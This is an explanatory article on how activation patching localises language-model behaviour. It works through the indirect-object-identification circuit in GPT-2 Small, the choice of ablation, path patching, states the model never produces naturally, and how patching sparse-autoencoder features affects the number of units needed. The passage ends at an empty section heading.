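# Counting the features needed to localise a language model behaviour by activation patching

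## The question and the test task

Activation patching is a method for finding which parts of a language model's internal computation matter for a given behaviour. A researcher runs the model on two similar sentences, copies some internal values from one run (the target run) into the other (the base run), and measures how far the base run's output moves towards the target run's. Copying every value would only reproduce the target run, so the informative cases are those where only some values are copied. If editing a few internal units is enough to transfer a behaviour between runs, the question is how many units it takes and whether that number depends on how the model's internals are described.

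The number of features needed may well depend on how the model's internal state is divided into units. The state is a long list of numbers, and a unit can be a single number or a pattern across the whole list. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) found that patching patterns from a learned dictionary brought a model's output equally close to its target with fewer patches and smaller edits than patching principal components (the directions along which the internal values vary most). The number of patches needed can therefore be used to compare ways of dividing the state.

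### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector. In GPT-2 Small, a model with 124 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019 and that has become a standard specimen for this kind of work, the vector has 768 entries. From there it is easiest to follow Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, who describe the model as a stack of layers that communicate through one running vector per token position, the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. If $h_0$ is the starting vector, the stream after layer $\ell$ is

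$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right),$$

where $\text{Attn}_k$ and $\text{MLP}_k$ are the vectors that the two halves of layer $k$ added. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step, layer normalisation.) Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can subtract one contribution and put another in its place.

The attention half of a layer consists of several heads working in parallel, with 12 per layer in GPT-2 Small and 144 across its 12 layers. A head moves information between tokens. At each position, it computes how much weight, or attention, to give each position up to that point, then adds a transformed mixture of the information there to the stream. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) half works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a longer list, typically four times as long as the stream is wide, applies the same nonlinear function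 to every entry, and projects the result back down. The entries of the longer list are called neurons. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) notes that "neuron" can also mean a single dimension of any activation, but the paper studies only MLP neurons, which is the usual sense.

After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so the difference between two logits determines the ratio between the two probabilities. A token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable.

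### Features and superposition

Single neurons are the obvious units to patch. In an MLP layer, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which is some reason to expect individual neurons to mean something. This reason doesn't apply to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the stream, together with all the matrices that read from it and write to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so its 768 coordinates are in that sense arbitrary. Training does seem to make these coordinates somewhat different from other directions, but Cunningham and colleagues did not find them any more interpretable than random directions.

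Researchers therefore look for features. In the simplest case, a feature is a direction in activation space, with a coefficient that measures how strongly it is present in each input. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines a feature more broadly as any geometric structure that predicts a concept and causally affects its expression. The survey also cites substantial evidence that some representations are not linear, so treating features as directions is an approximation that works in some settings.

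Even in MLP layers, a neuron is often polysemantic, meaning that it responds strongly to several unrelated things. The best-known explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) develops this idea in small artificial networks. For example, a model can represent three features in a layer of two neurons by placing them in the plane at angles of 120 degrees. One feature can lie along the first neuron's axis, but that neuron's activation then also depends on the other two. This does little harm when only one feature is active. A reading along its direction gives 1, and a reading along either of the others gives −½, which a cut-off at zero removes. When two features are active together, each reads as only ½. The arrangement therefore works well only if features are sparse, meaning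 that few of them are active on any one input. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that rare features are natural candidates for superposition, while frequent ones may require directions that overlap less.

Superposition remains a hypothesis in large language models. Barez and colleagues stress that the existence of polysemantic neurons does not prove it, and they cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which neurons became polysemantic even though there were enough neurons for every feature to have its own. For counting, whether neurons mix features matters more than why. If each neuron mixes several features, a single feature is likely to be spread over many neurons, and one would have to patch many of them to change it. Units that line up with the features should need fewer patches.

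### Indirect object identification

Testing that expectation requires a behaviour with a clear right answer. The usual choice is indirect object identification (IOI), which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used to study GPT-2 Small. The model has to continue a sentence such as this one:

> Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to

The correct continuation is "Bob". Alice is the subject and Bob is the indirect object. Because the subject's name occurs twice, a simple rule is enough: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 templates, using names, places and objects that are each one token long.

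GPT-2 Small is good at choosing between the two names. Over 100,000 prompts, it ranked the indirect object above the subject 99.3% of the time. The indirect object's logit was higher by 3.56 on average, which corresponds to being about 35 times as probable as the subject. The model gave the indirect object an average probability of only 49%, however. Most of the rest must be on words other than the two names, such as "the".

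GPT-2 Small scores lower on a stricter test. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) counted a success only when the first word the model produced was the right name, and the model succeeded on 79.7% of 300 prompts. It failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which the object changing hands was "the keys", but on only 7.5% of the prompts with any of the seven other objects. An average over IOI prompts can therefore hide very large differences between wordings that look interchangeable.

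Patching also needs a second sentence to copy from. Cunningham and colleagues changed the indirect object, for instance by putting "Vanessa" where the base sentence has "Bob":

> Then, Alice and Vanessa went to the store. Alice gave a snack to

Other substitutions bring out other parts of the computation. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give a list of them, which looks like this when one carries it over to Alice and Bob:

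| Names in the counterfactual sentence | Right answer | What patching can trace |
|---|---|---|
| Alice and Vanessa … Alice | Vanessa | Where the model represents the identity of a name |
| Alice and Bob … Bob | Alice | Both the identity and the position of the indirect object |
| Bob and Alice … Bob | Alice | The identity only, since the indirect object stays in second place |
| Alice and Bob … Carol | None | Whether a name occurs twice at all |
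| Carol and Dan … Erin | None | All the components relevant to the task |

When Vanessa replaces Bob, "Alice" still occurs twice in both sentences. The parts of the model that detect the repetition should therefore do nearly the same thing in both runs, and copying their values from one run to the other should change very little. A small count on this pair of sentences is evidence that the model stores the name it is about to produce in a compact form, but it is much weaker evidence of how the model selects that name.

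### The circuit in GPT-2 Small

Wang and colleagues set out to explain the selection. Working backwards from the logits, they replaced the influence of one attention head at a time with its influence on a sentence with three unrelated names, as in the last row of the table. They looked for the heads whose replacement changed the logit difference most. The resulting circuit, a subset of the model's components that carries out the behaviour, has 26 heads in seven classes.

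In the example sentence, the circuit works roughly as follows. At the second "Alice", three duplicate-token heads attend back to the first "Alice" and write to the stream that the name has occurred before, and where. Two previous-token heads and four induction heads deliver the same signal by a parallel route. The previous-token heads record at the word after the first "Alice" (here "and") that "Alice" came before it. The induction heads, which match the current token to what followed its earlier occurrence, pick up that record at the second "Alice". At the final word, "to", four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) collect the signal and pass it to three name-mover heads, which then attend less to either "Alice" and more to "Bob". The name movers copy the name they attend to into the output. Two negative name-mover heads lower the score of the name they attend to; Wang and colleagues speculate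 that this protects the model from confident mistakes. The remaining eight heads are backup name movers, which take over the copying when a researcher ablates the regular ones (removes the information they carry).

The evidence is better for some of these roles than for others. When Wang and colleagues simulated a name mover attending fully to a name, that name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. But one of the duplicate-token heads and two of the induction heads have blurred attention patterns, and Wang and colleagues did not run several checks on these two classes.

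Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of only the four S-inhibition heads with their outputs on sentences in which the two names had swapped roles. The average logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model preferred "Alice" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Bob". Most of the effect came from the position of the repeated name, and less from its identity.

Whether 26 heads is a small number depends on the unit. It is 18% of the model's 144 heads, but only 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position, the unit Wang and colleagues used. When they ablated every head outside the circuit, the remaining 26 kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. A reduced circuit with 13 heads did at least as well on this test. They preferred the larger circuit because it stayed closer to the full model when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads from both circuit and model,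 although a more determined search found sets for which each circuit failed badly. So even for one behaviour in one model, counting only attention heads, four heads are enough to reverse the answer, 13 to reproduce it, and 26 to give a fuller account of what happens when heads are removed. Heimersheim and Nanda note that circuit research typically does not claim to have found the smallest possible set.

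Wang and colleagues left the MLP layers running, so none of these figures include them. But ablating every MLP layer after the first reduced the logit difference to −1.1, and the model could no longer do the task.

### Why a small count is useful

Attention heads are coarse units. The vector that a head writes can combine many features, so knowing that the head matters is not enough to identify which features are responsible for the behaviour. Features are finer units, but this is only an advantage if few of them are relevant, because someone has to inspect each one to see which texts activate it and how it affects the output. Cunningham and colleagues hoped that their result would generalise to other tasks, so that many behaviours could be understood with a single dictionary, using a few features for each.

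Patching can also have side effects. At any position, the residual stream carries information besides the name in question, such as the language of the text and the grammar of the sentence so far. An edit that moves the stream a long way may change some of this too, making it hard to know why the output moved. Patching fewer features often disturbs the stream less, but not always, because one large patch can shift it further than ten small ones. Cunningham and colleagues therefore reported the size of their edits alongside the number of features they patched.

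## How activation patching works

A patching experiment needs two sentences, a unit to patch and a number to read from the output. Take the pair in which Vanessa replaces Bob, and suppose a researcher wants to know how much one name-mover head in GPT-2 Small contributes to the answer. Wang and colleagues label this head 9.9, meaning head 9 of layer 9, with both counts starting at zero. The experiment has five steps:

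1. Run the model on the target sentence (the one with Vanessa) and store the vector that head 9.9 writes at the final word, "to".
2. Run the model on the base sentence (the one with Bob) and note the logits at "to".
3. Run the base sentence again. When the computation reaches head 9.9, put the stored vector in place of the one the head has just produced at "to".
4. Let the rest of the model compute as usual. Nothing before the head changes, but the MLP in the same layer and both halves of the last two layers now work from a different stream, so their outputs may change as well.
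5. Read the logits at "to" and compare them with those from step 2.

Both names are one token long, so every word has the same position in both sentences, and the researcher can insert the stored vector at the position it came from. The patched output usually lies between the outputs of the two unedited runs. In this case, the other two name movers should still attend to "Bob" and copy that name. The researcher can then repeat steps 3 to 5 for each of the other 143 heads, or for smaller units such as neurons or feature directions.

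### The indirect effect

To put a number on the change, let $m$ be a quantity computed from the output, such as the logit of "Vanessa" minus the logit of "Bob". Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, define the indirect effect of a unit $a$ as

$$\text{IE} = m\big(x_{\text{base}} \mid \text{do}(a = a_{\text{patch}})\big) - m(x_{\text{base}}),$$

where $a_{\text{patch}}$ is the value of $a$ in the target run. The "do" means that someone sets the value by hand while the input stays the same. With thousands of units, a separate run for each becomes too expensive, so Marks and colleagues estimate most of these effects from gradients.

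For example, replacing the outputs of the S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit lowered the average logit difference from 3.55 to −3.16, an indirect effect of −6.71. Wang and colleagues also reversed the heads' two signals separately. Reversing only the position of the repeated name lowered the logit difference to −0.99, an effect of −4.54, while reversing only its identity lowered it to 1.77, an effect of −1.78. The separate effects sum to −6.32, which is close to the joint effect, but effects need not add up like this in general.

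The term "indirect" comes from causal mediation analysis, a method for measuring how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied it to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, and they explain it with a medical example from Judea Pearl. A drug gives some patients headaches, they take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The drug then has a direct effect on the disease and an indirect effect through aspirin. In a language model, the change of input corresponds to the drug and an internal unit corresponds to the aspirin. Researchers measure the direct effect by changing the input while holding the unit at its old value, and the indirect effect by keeping the old input and giving the unit the value it would have had under the new one. They can run a model on the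 same sentence under any intervention, whereas nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

Vig and colleagues studied gender bias in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to about 13.1. They measured effects as proportional changes because the ratios varied so much between examples. The total effect of this substitution is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. Their effects are not on the same scale as the plain differences in the formula above.

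They also made an early count of the heads needed to reproduce an effect. On a set of sentences with ambiguous pronouns, they patched the attention weights of GPT-2 Small's heads, choosing at each step the head that added most to the indirect effect. Ten heads were enough to match the effect of patching all 144. Patching many of the heads reduced the effect, which lowered the total for all 144, so ten well-chosen heads could match that total even if the other 134 also had effects.

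### Sufficiency and necessity

Researchers often call the sentence that produces the behaviour "clean" and the altered one "corrupted". Denoising copies clean values into a corrupted run to test whether the patched units are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies corrupted values into a clean run to test whether the patched units are necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda use two tiny circuits to show that the two tests are not symmetric, and warn against treating them as if they were.

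Suppose units A and B both feed a third unit, C, and the logit difference is 4 when C is on and 0 when C is off. A and B are both on in the clean run and both off in the corrupted run. In the AND circuit, C turns on only when both A and B are on, while in the OR circuit either one is enough.

| Run | AND: logit difference | OR: logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4 | 4 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 |
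| Corrupted, with A restored | 0 (effect 0) | 4 (effect +4) |
| Clean, with A corrupted | 0 (effect −4) | 4 (effect 0) |

The results for B are the same. A researcher who only restores units one at a time will miss both A and B in the AND circuit, and one who only corrupts them one at a time will miss both in the OR circuit. The number of units needed also depends on whether the researcher is restoring the behaviour or breaking it. The AND circuit takes two units to restore and one to break, and these numbers are reversed for the OR circuit.

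*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) adds a third type of gate, the adder, in which each input contributes its own share. If A and B each added 2 points of logit difference, both tests would find both units. The paper also proves that the smallest circuit that reproduces the behaviour contains every connection into the AND gates and adders but only one into each OR gate. The smallest complete circuit, meaning one whose removal makes the behaviour disappear, contains every connection into the OR gates and adders but only one into each AND gate. The smallest count can therefore differ between the two criteria, even when the whole mechanism is known.

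Real models have something like OR gates. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because the backup name movers took over. From this test alone, the name movers would seem almost irrelevant. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work by McGrath and colleagues in which backups made up for only about 70% of the lost contribution, so ablation would show about 30% of the original component's contribution. AND-like cases can arise when components work in series, for instance when one head depends on the output of an earlier one.

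Restoring C alone brings the logit difference back to 4 in both circuits, because the clean value of C already reflects the clean values of A and B. A sufficient set may therefore contain only the features through which all the relevant information passes, and it can be much smaller than the mechanism that produced that information.

In the Bob and Vanessa example, neither sentence is corrupted, and the same patch can test both necessity and sufficiency. If the logit of "Bob" falls, the patched units were needed to keep it high. If the logit of "Vanessa" rises to its level in the target run, they were sufficient to produce that level. A patch can easily lower the logit of "Bob" without raising the logit of "Vanessa" that far. Cunningham and colleagues measured how close the base run's output came to the target run's, so their counts concern sufficiency.

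### What replaces the original value

Patching replaces a unit's original value with another, and the result depends on the replacement value. Suppose a unit has the value 6 on the Bob sentence, 4 on the Vanessa sentence and 5 on average over similar sentences with other names. Setting it to zero changes it by 6, but most of that change has nothing to do with the name. Setting it to the average changes it by 1, and copying the Vanessa value changes it by 2.

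Zero ablation sets a unit's activation to zero, which removes everything the unit carries, including any constant part that later layers rely on. Wang and colleagues considered zero an arbitrary value and found that it gave noisy results. Zero is less arbitrary for features in a sparse dictionary, since their coefficients are zero on most inputs. Marks and colleagues set units to zero when they had no second sentence to copy activations from.

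Mean ablation removes what varies across a reference set of sentences and keeps what is constant, so the choice of set matters a good deal. In every IOI sentence one name occurs twice, so an average over IOI sentences would preserve the information that a name is repeated. Wang and colleagues wanted to remove this too, so they averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. They also averaged within each template, so that each position always had the same grammatical role and the ablation preserved grammatical information.

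In a 2022 study of how models recall facts, Meng and colleagues instead corrupted the input by adding random noise to the token vectors at the start of the model, then restored clean values in later layers. This method needs no second sentence, but the result depends on the amount of noise. Zhang and Nanda found that with slightly less noise, the model could still recover the right answer.

Copying from a counterfactual sentence removes only what differs between the two sentences. In the Vanessa pair, a patch therefore leaves the language, grammar and subject roughly unchanged. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend counterfactual sentences for this reason. A variant, which Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) call resampling in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, copies from a sentence drawn at random from the same dataset. This usually removes much more than a name, because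 the two sentences have less in common. The choice can change the size of an effect, and Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that it may also change which circuit a search recovers for the same model and task.

### Path patching

Replacing a head's output affects every later component that reads it, and every component that reads those. Path patching restricts the replacement to one route. Wang and colleagues introduced the technique to find out which heads in the IOI circuit feed which others. To measure the direct influence of a head $h$ on a later head $r$, they run the model four times:

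1. They run both sentences and store all the activations, which takes two runs.
2. They run the base sentence with $h$ replaced and all other heads frozen at their base values, and record the input that $r$ would have received. The MLPs recompute, so routes through them count as direct.
3. They run the base sentence once more, give $r$ the recorded input, and let everything after $r$ recompute.

A small network from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues has two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, which add their outputs to a stream. The stream after the first layer is $A = x + f_0(x)$, and the network's output is $A + f_1(A)$. The first layer can therefore affect the output by two routes, directly or through the second layer. Suppose $f_0(x) = 2x$ and $f_1(A) = A^2$, with a base input of 1 and a counterfactual input of 0. In the unedited base run, the first layer adds 2 to the stream, so $A$ is 3 and the output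 is 3 + 9 = 12. On the counterfactual input, the first layer would add 0.

| Where the first layer's replaced value goes | Output | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Everywhere (ordinary patching) | 1 + 1 = 2 | −10 |
| Only into the second layer | 3 + 1 = 4 | −8 |
| Only straight to the output | 1 + 9 = 10 | −2 |

Ordinary patching gives the total of −10 but cannot show that most of it passes through the second layer. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that path patching can also distinguish two arrangements that otherwise look the same. Head A may influence the output only through head B, or it may do so directly while B reads A's signal and strengthens or weakens it.

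Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues adapted activation patching to test whole explanations. A researcher lists the paths thought to matter, feeds a counterfactual input into all the others, and checks how much the output changes. They tested the standard account of induction heads in a two-layer, attention-only model. In that account, an induction head relies on a previous-token head and otherwise reads the relevant tokens directly. An explanation scores 0% if it does no better than one in which the induction heads don't matter, and 100% if the model's loss (its prediction error) stays the same on every example. The standard account scored only 28.2%. Adding paths through which first-layer heads pass on information about the same tokens raised the score to 48.6%. The standard account had identified real connections but omitted many others that the model used.

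### States the model never produces

Every value that a researcher copies comes from a real run of the model, but the patched stream can combine part of a Vanessa state with part of a Bob state, and perhaps no sentence would produce that mixture. Researchers might then learn little from the model's response about how it normally works. The risk is probably greater with other interventions. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, ablation tends to take a model further from its usual states than copying from counterfactual sentences does.

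Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that, for most shapes of the set of natural states, some patches must produce states outside it. Suppose a model's natural states fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin. The points $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ both lie on its edge. Patching the second coordinate of $(0, r)$ into $(r, 0)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre and so outside the disc. Every such patch stays inside the set only if each coordinate can vary independently of the rest. If the set is also convex (without dents or holes), it has to be a box with sides parallel to the axes.

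Grant and colleagues then measured the problem in language models for three interventions: adding the average difference between two conditions, replacing a state with its reconstruction from a sparse autoencoder, and swapping parts of a state along learned directions (Boundless DAS). In each case, the edited states were further from the natural ones than two sets of natural states were from each other. They did not test replacing a whole head's output, so the size of the problem there is less clear. They also point to experiments that multiply a feature's value by as much as 15, which seems likely to move states far from natural ones.

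A patched state's departure from natural states does not affect the output if it lies in directions that all later layers ignore. It is worrying when it activates a part of the network that natural states leave inactive. Grant and colleagues construct an example with three hidden units whose sum is a score, where a positive score means class A. Natural inputs of class A activate either the first or the second unit, and inputs of class B activate none. Adding the average difference between the classes to one of the class B states raises its score from 0 to 0.5. All of that score comes from the third unit, which no natural input of either class activates, so the patch only appears to capture what makes an input belong to class A.

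When they moved the patched state to the nearest mixture of natural class A states, the third unit became inactive and the score returned to 0. They take this as confirmation that the effect came from leaving the natural range. The confirmation is imperfect, because the corrected state lies halfway between the two natural ones and is not a natural state either. In an extension of the example, the same patch gives the expected answer in some contexts and an unrelated class C in others, so a test on too few contexts would miss the problem.

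Their proposed remedy applies to methods that learn which directions to swap. If a swap is supposed to produce a state with certain properties, the remedy averages natural states that have those properties and penalises the learned swap for producing a state far from that average. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty moved Boundless DAS's edited states closer to natural ones without reducing its accuracy. On small synthetic tasks, a version of the penalty also made the learned directions work better on classes outside the training set.

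Grant and colleagues do not claim to have solved the problem. The penalty reduces all departures, harmful or not, and a small departure can still activate a silent pathway. They have no general way to tell which departures are harmful, since that depends on what the researcher wants to conclude. The penalty also cannot be used when copying a head's output or a dictionary feature's coefficient, because neither involves a learned swap. Researchers can still take the precautions that Grant and colleagues recommend for interventions in general, which are to report how far the patched states lie from natural ones and to test the same patch in different contexts.

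## Patching single features

The experiment with head 9.9 copied the head's whole output, including everything else in that vector that differed between the two runs. A finer patch moves a vector along one direction and leaves the perpendicular directions alone. Let $u$ be a direction of length 1, and let $x_{\text{base}}$ and $x_{\text{target}}$ be the vectors at the same place in the two runs. The edited vector is

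$$x' = x_{\text{base}} + \left(u \cdot x_{\text{target}} - u \cdot x_{\text{base}}\right) u,$$

where the dot product $u \cdot x$ measures how far $x$ extends along $u$. If the base vector is (3, 1) and the target vector is (5, 2), patching along the first axis gives (5, 1), and patching along the diagonal gives (4.5, 2.5). Both edits patch a single unit, but they transfer different information.

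### Coordinates, neurons and principal components

The simplest directions are the coordinates of the residual stream. Cunningham and colleagues mainly studied two open models, Pythia-70M, which has 512 of these coordinates, and Pythia-410M, which has 1,024. A researcher patches a coordinate by copying a single number from the target run.

Researchers can patch an MLP layer at its activations or its outputs. MLP activations are the values of the layer's neurons after the nonlinear function. MLP outputs are the coordinates of the shorter vector that the layer adds to the residual stream. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the usual reason to expect neurons to be meaningful applies only to the activations. The output projection then mixes the activations, so there is no similar reason to expect the output's coordinates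 to be meaningful.

If $h_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$ and $w_j$ is the direction in which the MLP's output projection writes it, the MLP output is $\sum_j h_j w_j$, plus a constant in some models. Patching neuron $j$ therefore changes the output by $w_j$ times the change in $h_j$. In effect, the neurons are a ready-made dictionary that reproduces the MLP output exactly.

Marks and colleagues use "neuron" loosely, to cover both activations and outputs. Arora and colleagues found that circuits made of activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of outputs, so readers need to know which one a "neuron count" refers to.

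Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a large sample of activations varies most, then the direction perpendicular to all earlier ones along which it varies most, and so on until there are as many principal components as dimensions. Together, the components describe any vector exactly. But PCA ranks directions by variance, and a direction with little variance can still have a large effect on the output.

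### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns its directions from a large sample of activations. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues trained, it turns an activation vector $x$ into a list of coefficients $c$ and then into a reconstruction $\hat{x}$:

$$c = \text{ReLU}(Mx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = M^{T}c = \sum_j c_j f_j.$$

Each row of the matrix $M$ is a feature direction $f_j$ of length 1. Multiplying $x$ by $M$ measures how far $x$ extends along each direction, and the bias $b$ shifts the results. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so a feature is either inactive or present in a positive amount. The researcher chooses $R$, the ratio of features to dimensions. Marks and colleagues used a ratio of 64, which gives 32,768 features for the 512 dimensions of Pythia-70M.

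Training adjusts $M$ and $b$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert c \rVert_1.$$

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty $\alpha$ times the sum of the coefficients, none of which is negative. A larger $\alpha$ leaves fewer features active and makes the reconstruction worse. Fixing the length of the feature directions stops the network from reducing the second term by making the directions longer and the coefficients smaller. Cunningham and colleagues varied $\alpha$ and found a smooth trade-off between sparsity and accuracy, with no obvious best point. They take this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to divide activations into sparse features.

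The penalty causes some error even when the dictionary contains exactly the right direction. Suppose $x = a f$ for one feature $f$. The loss is then $(a - c)^2 + \alpha c$, which is smallest at $c = a - \alpha/2$, so the reconstruction is too short by $\alpha/2$. If the feature is active in both runs, subtracting one run's coefficient from the other's cancels this shortfall. The shortfall remains if the feature is active in only one run, as a feature for the name "Vanessa" might be.

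Other SAEs select their active features differently. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no sparsity penalty. A JumpReLU SAE keeps each coefficient that exceeds a learned threshold.

A transcoder is also a sparse dictionary, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, whereas an SAE reconstructs the output from itself. A transcoder's coefficients therefore depend on the layer's input and its directions describe the output, so researchers can trace a feature's influence through the MLP. This need not reduce accuracy. *DifFRACT* (2026) compares SAEs and transcoders of the same architecture in an image-generation model and reports that transcoders did about as well or slightly better at equal sparsity in all six settings. This result is only indirect evidence about language models.

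| Unit | Number per token position, for a stream of width $d$ | What patching the full set copies |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream coordinate | $d$ | The whole stream at that layer |
| MLP activation | Typically $4d$ | The whole MLP output |
| MLP output coordinate | $d$ | The whole MLP output |
| Principal component of the stream | $d$ | The whole stream at that layer |
| SAE feature | $R$ times $d$ | The activation, except for the reconstruction error |
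| Transcoder feature | Set by the researcher, often well above $d$ | The MLP output, except for the prediction error |

### The patch formula and its limit

To patch SAE features, Cunningham and colleagues compute the coefficients at one layer in both runs. In the base run, they then replace the stream at each token position with

$$x' = x + \sum_{j \in F} \left(c_{\text{target},j} - c_{\text{base},j}\right) f_j.$$

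Here $x$ is the base run's original stream vector and $F$ is the set of features to patch. The bracket is the change that brings feature $j$ to its target value, and $f_j$ is the feature's direction. If "Vanessa" has the coefficient 0 in the base run and 4 in the target run, the patch adds four times the "Vanessa" direction. If "Bob" has 4 in the base run and 0 in the target run, the patch subtracts four times the "Bob" direction. The set $F$ is the same at every position, so patching one feature may change the stream at several tokens. Arora and colleagues, by contrast, treat the same unit at two positions as two units.

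Features with the same coefficient in both runs contribute nothing, which rules out most of the dictionary, but many features can remain. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that in Gemma-2-2B, which has 239,616 MLP neurons, about 10,700 to 31,100 SAE features per example had different values on the two inputs.

The formula edits the original vector $x$ and not its reconstruction, so the stream is unchanged when $F$ is empty. Information that the dictionary missed also stays where it was. Write each activation as its reconstruction plus an error, $x = \hat{x} + \varepsilon$. When $F$ contains every feature, the sum in the formula is $\hat{x}_{\text{target}} - \hat{x}_{\text{base}}$, and therefore

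$$x' = x_{\text{base}} + \hat{x}_{\text{target}} - \hat{x}_{\text{base}} = \hat{x}_{\text{target}} + \varepsilon_{\text{base}}.$$

The patched stream combines the target's reconstruction with the base run's reconstruction error. It differs from the target by $\varepsilon_{\text{base}} - \varepsilon_{\text{target}}$, which is zero only if the dictionary makes the same error on both sentences. In the example with (3, 1) and (5, 2), suppose the dictionary's only feature lies along the first axis. The errors are then (0, 1) and (0, 2), and the best possible patch gives (5, 1), one unit away from the target.

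A full set of principal components has no such limit, because it leaves no error. Patching all of them at every position gives the base run the target's exact stream, so the remaining layers produce the target's exact output. With sparse dictionaries, Cunningham and colleagues found that the smallest KL divergence they could reach between the patched and target outputs was larger when $\alpha$ was larger. A sparse dictionary may therefore remove most of the divergence with few features and still never reach a target that PCA reaches with enough components.

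Dictionary directions also overlap. If two features have a dot product of 0.3, raising the coefficient of one by 10 raises the reading along the other by 3. Running the patched stream through the SAE again might show that features outside $F$ have changed too. Principal components are perpendicular, so patching one leaves the readings along the others unchanged.

With a TopK SAE, a tiny change in the stream can cause a large change in the coefficients. A feature just below the cutoff has a coefficient of zero, and a slight push above the cutoff raises that coefficient to about the cutoff value. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, set one feature to zero at one layer of a Pythia model and recorded how the SAE at the next layer responded. On five pairs of TopK SAEs, this changed the set of active features in 74% to 89% of cases. In those cases, features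 that entered or left the set accounted on average for 73% to 84% of the squared change in the coefficients. For a pair of ReLU SAEs, whose coefficients have no such jump, the corresponding share was 5%.

Li also found that decoding the features that entered or left the active set gave a larger change in activation than the model itself had made. The reconstruction error must have offset part of that change. The patch formula keeps the old error, so with a TopK SAE it may move the residual stream too far, even when every coefficient is correct.

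### Why the basis changes the count

Suppose that an output score is $m = v \cdot x$, where $x$ is a stream of 512 numbers and $v = (1, 1, \ldots, 1)/\sqrt{512}$, and that the target differs from the base by $\delta$ along $v$. Each coordinate then differs by $\delta/\sqrt{512}$ and contributes $\delta/512$ to the change in score. Patching $k$ coordinates transfers $k/512$ of the effect, so it takes 461 coordinates to transfer 90%, since 90% of 512 is 460.8. If the dictionary contains $v$ and its coefficient is measured correctly, patching that one feature transfers the whole effect.

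Patching takes the most coordinates when the effect is spread equally across them. For another direction $v$ of length 1, coordinate $j$ contributes a share $v_j^2$ of the effect, and the researcher can start with the largest shares. If $v$ is chosen at random, about 230 of the 512 coordinates give 90% of the effect. If $v$ lies along one coordinate, that coordinate alone is enough, and a dictionary without a matching feature would need more units than the coordinates do. The count is small in the first case because the dictionary matches the effect, and sparsity alone does not guarantee a match.

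Low reconstruction error does not guarantee one either. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) considers activations that vary only along a single direction $v$ and proves that infinitely many TopK SAEs with $k$ of at least 2 can rebuild them perfectly. In the construction, two features lie at an angle $\theta$ on either side of $v$:

$$d_{+} = \cos\theta \, v + \sin\theta \, u, \qquad d_{-} = \cos\theta \, v - \sin\theta \, u,$$

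where $u$ is perpendicular to $v$. Equal amounts of the two features add up to a vector along $v$, because their sideways parts cancel. At $\theta = 60°$, rebuilding a vector of length $a$ takes a coefficient of $a$ on each. Patching both features would transfer the whole effect. Patching only one would transfer half of it and also push the stream sideways by about $0.87a$, in a direction that the activations never take. The reconstruction is perfect, but the count is now two, and neither feature represents $v$ by itself. The penalty in the SAE loss would discourage this arrangement, since the two coefficients add up to $2a$ where a single feature along $v$ would need only $a$. A TopK SAE has no such penalty.

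*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that SAEs in which some parts kept their random starting values remained competitive with fully trained ones on four standard measures. An SAE can therefore score well without having learned much about which directions the model uses. Patching tests this more directly, because a feature that scores well but has no effect on the behaviour will not reduce the number of features needed to localise it.

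### Error nodes

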